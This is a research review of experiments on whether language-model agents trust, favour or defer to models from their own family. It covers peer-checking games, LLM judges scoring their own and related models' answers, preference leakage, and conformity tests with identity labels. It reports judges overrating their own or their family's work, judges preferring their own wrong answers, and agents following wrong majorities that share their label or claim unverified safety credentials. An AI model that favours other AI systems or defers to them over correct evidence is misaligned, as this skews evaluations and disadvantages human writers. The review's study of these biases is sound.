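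Recovery also depended on the timing of the mistakes. When D failed in games 1 and 2, 57% of Sonnet's checks were on D's puzzle, compared with 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. Opus showed the same pattern, at 53% and 37%. Sonnet made almost the same number of checks per game in both cases (2.13 and 2.11), so consecutive failures changed whom it checked but not how often. These averages are rough, since they rest on five runs per model with a reliable D and ten for each pattern of failures.

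A model might check less simply because its memory shows that checks waste coins. Chen replies that a model trying only to save coins would ignore D's record, whereas checking usually rose when D failed. This answers the objection well, but it doesn't show which agents the models came to trust. Multiplying the averages suggests that GPT-5.1 made about 2.4 fewer checks per game when D was reliable. By the same estimate, only about 0.1 of that drop was in checks on D, and the rest was in checks on the puzzles of its own copies.

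Agents tended to check the puzzles in order, and D always had the fourth, so the score seems to measure trust in the whole team more than trust in D. The fixed order also prevents a fair comparison between trust in D and trust in the copies, so the game can't show whether agents prefer others from the same family.

Models that trusted others did well in this game. GPT-5.1 had the highest score in every scenario. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody submitted a password. This ranking depends on how severely the game penalizes delay. If wrong passwords killed the whole team and delay had no penalty, models that checked heavily would do much better.

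### How much checking is right

A trust score measures how an agent's checking changes, but not whether the agent checks the right amount. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested whether agents check the right amount in 324 simulated collaborations, each with three decisions. The prompts stated the costs and the rules that governed the partner's performance, so the researchers could calculate which action had the lowest expected cost. Of seven models, GPT-5.6 Sol chose that action most often (99% of the time) and Claude Haiku 4.5 least often (81%).

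Many of the models' mistakes looked like distrust. In 32 scenarios, the best choice was not to test a partner before the work began, but Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of them. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046. The models may just have overestimated the value of the information, which anyone counting tests would mistake for suspicion. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the opposite mistake in 8 of 42 scenarios, skipping a test that was worth its price, which could likewise be misread as trust.

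The value of a check also depends on how well the agent can find mistakes. Suppose a peer is wrong 20% of the time, a missed mistake costs 10 coins and a check costs one. If a check finds 80% of mistakes, it saves 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.6 coins on average, so it is worth buying. If the agent shares the peer's blind spots and finds only 40%, the check saves 0.8 coins, which is less than it costs. An agent that knew it shared blind spots with a copy of itself would have a good reason to check the copy less often, and this would look exactly like trust.

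### Picking the reliable peer

*Epistemic Context Learning* tests whether a model can identify the most reliable of four peers without paid checks. The model sees how the peers answered five earlier questions, but not the correct answers. In the adversarial version, one peer is always right and the other three are always wrong. The model has to name the most trustworthy peer before it sees the new question.

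On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, five models named the right peer 87–99% of the time when the peers gave answers without reasoning. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, three large models did so 85–93% of the time. Two small models, Qwen 3-4B and Qwen 3-8B, reached only 53% and 40% even after training, while guessing would give 25%. The GPQA test had only 40 questions, so its figures are approximate.

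The small models' problem was probably a lack of knowledge. A model that can't see the correct answers has to work out for itself who was right, and the record is of little use to a model that can't do the science. This test also avoids a limitation of real records, which is that a good record on one task may not carry over to another. *Σ-Mem* (2026) points out that a peer that is reliable at mathematics may be unreliable at finding facts.

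Training a model to get the final answer right didn't necessarily teach it to use its peers' records. The researchers tested this by having the peer with the good record give a wrong answer and the peer with the bad record a correct one. A model that relied on the records should have done much worse. But when the peers explained their reasoning, a small Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, because it had mostly learned to judge the current answers.

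The proposed remedy splits the task into two steps. The model first reads only the record and is rewarded for naming the reliable peer. It then answers the new question using its own notes on the peers. With two peers that gave no reasoning, this method raised accuracy from 73% to 81% on mathematics and from 76% to 89% on programming. Splitting the task but rewarding only the final answer gave 76% on mathematics and 77% on programming, so most of the gain came from rewarding the right choice of peer.

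Training had less consistent effects with four peers. In the adversarial test on MMLU-Pro, it raised Qwen 3-8B's accuracy from 70% to 83%, but Qwen 3-4B's fell from 84% to 82%.

Recognising a reliable peer is different from relying on one. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash both named the right peer at least 98% of the time on MMLU-Pro. When that peer suddenly gave wrong answers, GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 88% to 79%, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 98% to 67%. Gemini seems to have relied on its chosen peer much more.

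### Controls for same-family preference

None of these experiments was designed to test whether agents trust models from their own family more. In a second version of the test in *Epistemic Context Learning*, the reliable peer ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the three weaker peers ran on much smaller models. A Gemini model could therefore pick the Gemini peer for its quality alone. A test of same-family preference needs related and unrelated peers of equal quality.

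Two equally accurate peers may not look equally accurate to an agent, because it can't detect the mistakes it shares with them unless it is given the correct answers. Suppose a related peer and an unrelated peer each make 20 mistakes in 100 answers, and the agent shares 10 of the related peer's mistakes but only 4 of the unrelated peer's. Without the correct answers, the agent can notice at most 10 mistakes by the related peer and 16 by the unrelated one. It may then choose the related peer even if neither is named. To prevent this, the experimenter can reveal the correct answers or match the peers on the number of mistakes the agent can detect.

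Experiments on identity labels need a condition with no label as well as true and false labels. Suppose an agent checks 30% of a peer's answers under the name of its own model family, 45% under a rival's name and 35% with no name, and the peer's record is the same each time. The gap between the two named conditions is 15 points. Comparing each with the unlabelled condition shows that 5 of those points come from extra trust in the agent's own family and 10 from extra suspicion of the rival.

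Researchers can also look for favouritism in the ratings agents give, in graphs of who agrees with whom, and in how agents divide points. But an agent can favour a peer in any of these ways without depending on that peer. The table below covers the measures of trust itself.

| Measure | Question it can answer | Matched quality | True and false labels | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How does the agent describe its peer? | The same work and track record for every peer | Swap family names on the same profile | Ask about the profile without a family name |
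| Investment game | Will the agent risk money on being repaid? | The same repayment history, plus a version in which the peer can return nothing | Swap family names on the same history | Show only the history |
| Persuasion | Does the peer's identity or relationship to the agent change the effect of an argument? | The same argument after an equally long conversation | Put each family name on the same argument | Leave the argument unsigned |
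| Paid checking | Does a good record make the agent check less than it would without memory? | The same error rate, equally detectable mistakes and a random checking order | Swap family names on the same record | Show the record and messages without family names |
| Picking from a record | Can the agent tell which peer is reliable? | One test with a better peer to measure skill, and one with equally good peers to measure preference, both with correct answers shown | Swap family names between equally good peers | Record which peer the agent picks when neither has a family name |

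## Experiments in which models judge one another's work

Developers often use a language model as a judge, to score another model's answer or to pick the better of two. Most experiments on whether these judges are fair don't tell the judge which model wrote each answer, so a judge that favours answers from its own model or model family must be responding to the text. It may recognise the author from the text, or it may just prefer that kind of writing. The early experiments tried to find out which explanation accounts for models favouring their own work.

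### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that model judges favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarised news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by a person or another model. In one test it picked the better summary of each pair, and in another it tried to identify the one it had written. Every pair appeared in both orders because the order affected the models' choices. GPT-4 reversed 25% of its choices when the order was swapped, and Llama 2 reversed 89%.

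All three models tended to prefer their own summaries. Some of those summaries may have been better, so the researchers compared how often each model in a pair chose its own summary over the other's. If GPT-4 picks its own summary over GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, a GPT-3.5 judge with the same standards should pick its own 30% of the time. For every pair of models, the two figures added up to more than 100%. This suggests favouritism but doesn't prove it, because a GPT-3.5 judge choosing at random would pick its own summary half the time, which would bring the total to 120% without any favouritism.

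GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy. To test whether recognition affected preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Training on 500 articles brought their accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them, in a roughly linear relationship. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. The training hadn't improved the summaries, since judges slightly preferred those written before it.

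Panickssery and colleagues say that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The training used pairs of summaries in the same format as the test, so one worry is that a model that has learned to pick the summary it wrote may keep picking it when asked which is better.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025, first appeared in 2024) proposed a rival explanation, in which judges favour any text that is predictable to them, whether or not they recognise it as their own. A model's own writing usually is predictable to it. This is measured by perplexity, which is low when the model would have given each successive word a high probability.

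They first measured self-preference in eight models, using conversations in which a person had already chosen between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest of the eight. Noise in the human choices may explain part of it. People had preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these 2,238 comparisons, so some of the 278 exceptions were probably odd votes that a fair judge would also have disagreed with.

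The researchers then grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity. In four of the six models they could test this way, the judge favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For these four, it made little difference whether the judge had written the predictable answer itself. In later tests on Llama models, perplexity also affected the judges more than it affected people. But the analysis leaves out GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference, because OpenAI doesn't release the probabilities needed to calculate its perplexity. One of the four models, oasst-pythia-12b, also tended to underrate its own answers, so favouring predictable text doesn't always produce self-preference.

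The best way to distinguish the two explanations is to give a judge two answers, one of them its own, that are equally good and that it finds equally predictable. The judge should still prefer its own answer if recognition is responsible, but have no preference if familiarity is responsible. Wataoka and colleagues' comparison comes close to this test, and its results favour familiarity.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In a review of this literature, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) cites two papers, by Davidson and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues, that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. He also cites *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which found that rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. This shows that style matters, but it fits both explanations, because rewriting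 removes clues about the author and also makes the two answers more equally predictable.

### From a judge's own work to its family's

Either explanation could also apply when a judge rates a related model's work. The judge may mistake the writing for its own, or may find it predictable because the two models were trained on similar text. But a high rating shows a same-family preference only if it is higher than the work deserves.

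Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to estimate what each answer deserved. Their statistical model predicts the judge's score for an answer as

judge's score = a + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote it) + λ (if a relative wrote it) + error

Here, a is the judge's general leniency, adjusted for the quality it is rating, such as completeness. β is how much the judge's score rises when the human score rises by one point. γ is the self-preference, and λ is the same-family preference. The judge's own answers don't count towards λ, so a judge that overrates only its own answers has a λ of zero.

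Suppose a judge gives answers from models in its own family an average score of 8.0 and answers from other models 7.2, while human raters give them 7.7 and 7.2. The gap is 0.8 points in the judge's scores and 0.5 in the human raters' scores. If β is 1, the higher quality of the family's answers accounts for 0.5 points of the judge's gap, and same-family preference accounts for the remaining 0.3.

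The size of the same-family preference depends on β, the change in a judge's score for each one-point change in the human score. Some judges spread their scores more widely than people do. With a β of 1.6, a human gap of 0.5 would account for the whole 0.8 gap in the judge's scores, and there would be no same-family preference. With a β of 0.6, quality would explain only 0.3 points of that gap, and the preference would be 0.5. Subtracting human scores from a judge's scores therefore isn't enough, so Spiliopoulou and colleagues estimate β separately for each judge.

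One study had nine models answer 596 prompts and then judge the answers, while three trained people rated each answer on the qualities that applied to it. Claude and GPT judges gave models from their own family higher scores than the human ratings justified, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet overrated the answers of other Claude models even though they hardly overrated their own. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, especially on whether they stuck to the source.

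These biases were small. Self-preference was around 0.02, while average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0. However, the models' scores were so close that 0.02 could change the order of some models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

The human ratings are the weakest part of the method. If they are noisy, the regression will underestimate β, as in the example with a β of 0.6. Claude and GPT models that wrote better answers would then seem to benefit from family favouritism. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but most scores were high, and a measure that corrects for chance agreement was only 0.28. Spiliopoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with scores from other models in place of the human ones, and also controlled for answer length. The family effects for Claude and GPT remained each time, which makes noise a less likely explanation.

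More recent work has found family effects in other models. Żatuchin, Awuni and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open-weight models and never let a judge score its own output. Judges still rated their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher. Philipp and colleagues (2026) used medical questions, with physicians' ratings for comparison, and found a same-family advantage of 6.6 points among GPT models and 11.5 among Google's Gemma models. Some families therefore seem to show a family preference, but the Llama and Mistral results suggest that sharing a developer isn't enough to produce it.

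### Judges that share mistakes

A family name is only a crude guide to similarity, so Goel and colleagues compared judges and models by how similar their mistakes were, using CAPA, their chance-corrected measure of agreement described earlier.

The observed agreement on a multiple-choice question is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. If one model gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the observed agreement is 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.43. The measure averages this over all questions.

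Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. Suppose each model gives the correct option a probability of 0.8 on average, and each question has three wrong options. By chance, the models agree on the correct option with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and on the same wrong option with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.013, for a total of about 0.653. If they agree 75% of the time, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A value of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would. Unlike CAPA, an older measure called error consistency counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even if they are different.

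Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, marking each answer right or wrong without seeing the correct one. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The average correlation between marks and similarity was 0.84, but this partly reflects accuracy, because weak models differ more from a strong judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge.

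A judge can favor a model from its own family enough to rank it above a more accurate one. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, where the researchers could check the answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

A judge can't mark down mistakes it shares with the model it is judging, so its scores can be biased even if it favours no model. Hiding which model wrote the work can't remove this bias, and choosing a judge from another family will help only if that judge makes different mistakes.

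### Judges whose relatives wrote the training data

Models can also become related when one learns from another's output. Many developers train new models on answers written by an established one, and may then use the established model to judge the new ones. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such judges favour the models trained on their answers. The paper distinguishes three ways a judge can be related to the model that wrote the training data: the two can be the same model, one can descend from the other, or they can belong to the same family. The main experiment tests the case in which they are the same model.

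Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They used versions of Mistral and Qwen that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so that earlier training on other models' answers wouldn't affect the results. Two of the trained copies then answered a shared set of questions, and the two models whose answers they had been trained on each judged which copy's answers were better.

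The preference leakage score measures how much better a student model does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o picks its student's answers over those of Gemini's student 60% of the time, and Gemini picks them 40% of the time. The GPT-4o student's average win rate is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that average. Gemini's student wins 60% of the time with Gemini as the judge and 40% with GPT-4o, so it also gains 20%, and the score for the pair is 20%.

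The scores for GPT-4o and Gemini were 24% with Mistral students and 28% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini they were 16% and 22%, but for GPT-4o and Llama they were close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%).

A difference in quality can't explain the large scores, because both judges saw the same pairs of answers. But the score only compares the judges with each other, so it doesn't show which judge was right. All the large scores involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have had such similar preferences that neither student gained from being judged by its own teacher. If so, being a judge's student isn't enough to get a higher rating, and the effect depends on how far the two teachers' preferences differ.

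The students probably picked up their teachers' style along with their knowledge. The smallest students produced the highest scores, which Li and colleagues tentatively attribute to small models learning mainly surface features, such as format, that recur throughout the training data. The effect also grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher and was strongest on subjective questions. Judges found it hard to recognise their own students' writing but still seem to have preferred it, which suggests that the preference came from familiarity rather than recognition.

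A buyer who chooses a judge from a different company than the model being tested may still get a biased one if the tested model learned from answers that the judge's company supplied.

### When a judge's own answer really is better

Strong models often write better answers than their competitors, so they should often prefer their own. It is hard to say how often on summaries and conversation. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. Each of eleven judges compared its own answers with those of the same seven models.

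The researchers looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. They counted a judge's preference for its own answer as legitimate if that answer was correct and harmful if it wasn't. When the strongest judges preferred their own answers, they were right more than 95% of the time in mathematics and between 81% and 89% of the time on the other two tasks.

But these figures make strong models look like better judges than they are. If a judge's own answer were the correct one in 95 of 100 such cases, it could pick that answer every time without reading either, and its preference would still be legitimate 95% of the time. The informative cases are those where the judge's answer was wrong. Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate of the judges, preferred its own wrong answer to a correct one 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models generally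 made fewer mistakes but were more likely to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge that chooses its own wrong answer may not be showing self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong is likely to have trouble judging answers to it too. If it guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer about half the time. A judge that has misunderstood the question may also prefer wrong answers, whichever model wrote them.

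Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks its own wrong answer over the correct one 60% of the time, and picks the other model's wrong answer 55% of the time, self-preference accounts for only 5 percentage points. For open-ended tasks, where no answer is simply wrong, the researchers used answers that other models had rated as inferior.

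Researchers repeated four earlier sets of experiments with this control, covering 16 judges and 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the self-preference measured in the usual way remained. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers.

The bias disappeared on the summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, among other cases. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 47–49% of the time and other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. This reversal is based on fewer than 200 summaries. It also depends on the substitutes being as bad as GPT-4's own summaries, which the method can't guarantee because it establishes only that both were worse than a third summary. Still, the original result is hard to treat as strong evidence that GPT-4 favours its own writing.

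Some large models still showed a sizeable bias toward their own answers. On factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B had a gap of 19 points on the same questions and 20 points in mathematics, though the mathematics figure comes from only 20 examples. The results were similar when the researchers compared only answers that reached the same wrong conclusion, so the remaining bias seems to come from how the answers were written or argued.

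The two papers also report different results on whether step-by-step reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges who reasoned before deciding were less likely to pick their own wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and reasoning seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models.

Żatuchin cites two other results from 2026 that suggest self-preference is more a trait of particular models than of models in general. Yang and colleagues gave 20 judges pairs of equally good answers; eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. Guey and Bougault used a program to check whether answers followed instructions and found no self-preference in four mid-sized models, although their test could have missed an effect smaller than 13 points.

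Family preference hasn't been tested as strictly. Chen and colleagues leave it to future work. Roytburg and colleagues' control doesn't separate models in the judge's own family from other models. If some of the substitute answers came from that family, a judge that favoured the whole family would appear less biased than it was. Spiliopoulou and colleagues account for the quality of the answers, but not for the judge's confusion on hard questions. Replacing a wrong answer from a model in the judge's family with an equally wrong one from an unrelated model would show how much of the family effect remains.

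### A shared taste for AI-written text

If judges prefer familiar text, they may also prefer AI-written text in general, because language models resemble each other more than they resemble people. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested this in situations where an AI assistant might choose on someone's behalf. The researchers collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 academic papers and 250 films. Five models wrote descriptions of the same items, and each model then chose between a human description and an AI one, with each pair shown in both orders.

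All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones between 77% and 95% of the time. People given the same choice picked GPT-4's only 36% of the time, so qualities that people also value don't fully explain the models' preference. Laurito and colleagues warn that AI assistants with this preference could put people who write without AI at a disadvantage.

The same five models wrote and judged the descriptions, so Żatuchin could also re-analyse the published results to check whether each model liked its own writing best. The table shows how often the AI description beat the human one.

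| Items described | Judge's own model wrote it | Another model wrote it | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 |
| Academic papers | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 |

Across all three sets, the advantage for a judge's own model was 1.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of −0.8 to 4.6. To check whether chance could explain it, Żatuchin shuffled which judge counted as each writer's "own" model. Of the 120 possible arrangements, 17 gave an advantage at least as large. A true advantage of 5 points would have been statistically significant 97% of the time, so a large one is unlikely, but the data can't rule out one of 2 or 3 points.

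The data provide little evidence about model families, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only two models from the same developer. Each chose the other's descriptions less often than expected, by 2.2 points on average, but the difference wasn't significant. The models are also old, with none released after 2024. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so whether models share one taste matters to his business. His numbers come from Laurito and colleagues' public data, so anyone can check them.

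He also applied his method to an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024) and got a different result. In that experiment, four models answered questions after reading two passages, one retrieved from a collection of documents and one written by a model. They relied on the model-written passage most when they had written it themselves. Their average bias toward it was 0.60 for their own text, 0.56 for text by another model in the same family and 0.39 for text from the other family.

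The likely reason is that a passage a model writes to answer a question matches the answer the model would already give, so the model agrees with the passage when it reads it back. It may also agree with a passage by another model in its family. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, every writer described the same item from the same facts, so the judges had much less to agree or disagree about. Family preference may therefore be stronger when agents assess claims than when they compare sales pitches, though two experiments with such different tasks can only suggest this.

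### Scoring with names attached

Naming the source of a piece of work can affect how a model judges it, an effect that unsigned tests exclude. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by labelling each summary with its source and then swapping the labels. On one of the two sets of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary that carried their own name, even though they hadn't written it. The swap made no clear difference to either model on the other set, or to Llama 2 on either set. Żatuchin reports that Chae and colleagues (2026) also found that a "self" label alone changed judges' scores.

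AI judges in working systems can also see model names. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) tests the effect of these names in TRUST, a system that rates political statements. Three AI judges score each statement for reasoning, respect for others and emotional appeal. One judge is told to be critical, one to be balanced and one to be charitable. If their scores differ enough, each sees the other two judges' scores and reasons and can revise its own. The judges normally see which model each peer runs on. They also see the name of the fact-checking model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

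Dietrich ran the system on 30 statements, with and without the names. Three teams each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and a fourth had one judge running on each model. He measured how far the judges moved toward their peers' average score when they revised. If the peers' average was below a judge's own score, lowering that score by one point would count as +1 and raising it by one point would count as −1.

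| Team | Movement toward peers, names shown | Movement toward peers, names hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.239 | 0.208 | +0.030 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.469 | 0.432 | +0.037 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.653 | 0.566 | +0.087 |
| One of each | 0.391 | 0.422 | −0.031 |

Judges in single-model teams followed their peers slightly more when they could see the names, and judges in the mixed team followed them slightly less. Dietrich concludes that mixed teams are less vulnerable to this bias. He found almost no difference when he hid the peers' names but not the fact-checker's, and suggests that the two kinds of name have opposite effects that cancel out.

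The data are too noisy to support either conclusion. None of the differences is statistically significant, as Dietrich acknowledges. He ran one version, with all names shown, twice under the same settings, and the Gemini team's result changed from 0.407 to 0.469. That change of 0.062 is bigger than every difference in the table except GPT-5.2's.

GPT-5.2 judges moved their scores a long way toward their peers' even when no names were shown, so the peers' scores and arguments must have mattered much more than their identity. This experiment measured how far judges moved toward a peer's score, whereas the unsigned experiments measured how highly they rated a peer's work. Every name shown was true, so the design can't separate the effect of a judge seeing its own model's name from the effect of seeing any name.

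## Experiments on whose wrong answers an agent accepts

If an agent has answered a question correctly by itself, switching to a peer's wrong answer is always a mistake. An experimenter can change the peer's name and measure whether this affects how often the agent switches. Soffer and colleagues did this using the names of model families, the words "AI" and "human", and colours.

### Seven peers who agree on a wrong answer

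The design comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s. As Soffer and colleagues describe them, Asch asked a participant which of three lines matched another in length, after seven to nine actors posing as fellow participants had all given the same, obviously wrong answer. Participants gave that wrong answer too on about 32% of these trials.

The new version tested twelve open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, four each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The nine tasks included a text version of Asch's line-comparison test, school and university exam questions, and logic puzzles. Each question that a model answered correctly on its own was repeated in a new conversation, where all seven peers gave the same wrong letter without reasons. The conformity rate is the share of these trials in which the model switched to that letter.

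Without labels, the models conformed 13.3% of the time. Labels changed this as follows.

| Type of label | Majority shares the model's label | Majority has the other label | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 |
| Colour | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 |

Ten of the twelve models conformed more to a same-family majority than to an unlabelled one, but the average rise of 3.1 points wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). Conformity to a majority from the other family was 6.4 points lower than to an unlabelled one, a significant difference. When the labels were AI and human instead, models conformed significantly more to an AI majority than to an unlabelled one, and about equally to human and unlabelled majorities. They may have assumed that unlabelled participants were human, or their training to defer to people may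 have offset the tendency to conform less to a different group.

The same-family result is weak because of one model, Llama-3.2-3B. It was the smallest of the twelve and conformed on 40.8% of the unlabelled trials, while no other model exceeded 16.9%. Every label made it conform less, including its own family's. Judging from the averages, it conformed about 12 points less to a Llama majority than to an unlabelled one, which cancelled much of the other models' rise. Without it, the average rise is 4.4 points and significant (p = 0.002). This model behaves unlike the rest, but dropping a model after seeing its results is a weak basis for a conclusion.

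The direct comparison between the two labelled majorities is better evidence, because each model received the same system prompt in both conditions and only the tags beside the answers differed. Across all twelve models, the gap is 9.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.8 to 12.1. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the models as independent when they come from only three families.

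### What could explain the gap

Soffer and colleagues scripted the seven answers instead of generating them with a model, so the peers' answers were the same under every label. Their quality and style therefore cannot explain the gap, which reflects only what the models were told about their peers.

The other family was always GPT, and none of the tested models was a GPT model, so the low rate of 6.9% might reflect what the models had learned about GPT in particular. A bad reputation isn't necessary for the effect, because the majority labelled Group Green, which has no reputation, had even less influence. But GPT's reputation could still have changed the size of the effect, since the models might have discounted GPT less than Group Green because they respected it. Testing GPT models too, and varying the rival family, would settle this.

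The models may also have taken the mention of groups as a hint, as in the objection to Tajfel's experiments. The family prompt describes some participants as models "like you", but that phrase can't be the whole explanation, because the colour prompt doesn't include it and its gap was larger. The mention of groups could still have been a hint, although a working system that mentions model families in its prompts would give its agents the same hint.

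The possibility that related models share mistakes doesn't justify treating the two majorities differently either. An agent could reasonably give seven related models less weight than seven independent ones, but each labelled majority came from a single family, so this would be a reason to discount both.

People seem to react to group labels much more strongly than models do. Soffer and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Abrams and colleagues (1990), in which people conformed 58% of the time to a wrong majority from their own group and 8% to one from another group. They give a baseline of 32% for people. The gap between the two groups was 50 points, compared with an average of 9 for the models. The comparison is rough because the people answered in public and the majority was obviously wrong, while the models often answered difficult exam questions and conformed most on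 the tasks that other models found hardest. A model that got a hard question right partly by luck has some reason to listen to seven peers who disagree.

### One correct ally

Asch also had one of the actors give the correct answer, and conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5%. But with no labels, one correct peer among the seven left the language models' average conformity almost unchanged, at 14.1%. The four largest models conformed slightly less, but five of the smaller ones conformed more. Small and medium-sized models mostly held on to the wrong answer until the correct peers approached a majority.

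With family labels, the effect of an ally depended on whose side it seemed to be on.

| Family label on the wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from the model's own family | Correct ally from GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own family | 16.4% | 15.5% | 21.6% |
| GPT | 6.9% | 3.2% | 7.1% |

A correct answer from GPT made the models more likely to follow their own family's wrong answer. If they had ignored GPT's answer, conformity would have stayed near 16.4%. One possible explanation is that tags attract little attention when every peer has the same one, but a single dissenter with a different tag makes the list look like a disagreement between two groups, and the model sides with its own.

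The same thing happened, more weakly, when the dissenter was human. One correct human answer raised conformity to a wrong AI majority from 17.4% to 20.0%, though the evidence for this increase is weak (p = 0.045, with no correction for the paper's many comparisons). Soffer and colleagues worry about situations where a human reviewer objects to a change that several AI reviewers have approved, and another agent decides which comments to act on.

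### Reasoning and credentials

These results all come from models that answered immediately. When models were told to reason first, conformity to an unlabelled majority fell by half, to 6.7%. Neither the same-family rate (8.1%) nor the GPT rate (4.7%) differed significantly from that new baseline, so Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning suppresses most of the identity effects.

This overstates what reasoning did. The two labelled rates still differed significantly, by 3.3 points (p = 0.002). Reasoning removed about two-thirds of the gap, but partly because the models conformed less to everyone. Without reasoning, they were 2.4 times as likely to follow their own family as to follow GPT, and with reasoning they were still 1.7 times as likely. Reasoning did stop the GPT ally from backfiring, since conformity to the model's own family was 8.4% with that ally and 8.1% without it.

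A further experiment replaced the group names with safety credentials. Each model was told that some participants had passed a safety audit, or had received safety training, and that others hadn't. Models told they had the credential followed a wrong majority 23.5% of the time if its members had it too, and 2.9% if they didn't. Adding an ally without the credential raised conformity to the credentialed majority to 35.8% instead of lowering it.

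Models told that they lacked the credential still followed the credentialed majority 18.9% of the time, compared with 11.8% for peers who also lacked it. A claim about reliability therefore outweighed shared membership. If a model family's name also suggests reliability, an agent might follow a well-regarded model from another family over models from its own. The credential was only an unverified sentence in the prompt, so any agent able to write such a sentence about itself could gain the same influence.

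### Peers with similar personas

When outsiders are always wrong, ignoring them looks like good judgement. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tested cases in which the outsiders were right. It grouped agents by persona, a one-sentence description of a fictional person, rather than by model family, and counted peers with personas similar to the agent's own as its in-group. An agent running on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3-8B answered a question alone and then saw answers from two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a different one.

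When both peers gave wrong answers, the agents tended to adopt the answer of the peer whose persona was more like their own. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o adopted that peer's answer 4 percentage points more often than the other's when the persona was only slightly closer to its own. The difference grew to 21 points when one persona was almost the same as its own and the other was unrelated. For Qwen3-8B, the difference grew from 0 to 36 points.

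The preference for similar peers was weaker when the agent saw only one peer. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 38% of the time from a similar peer and 31% of the time from a dissimilar one. Qwen3-8B usually adopted the wrong answer from either kind of peer (76% and 73%), and similarity affected it mainly when it had to choose between two peers.

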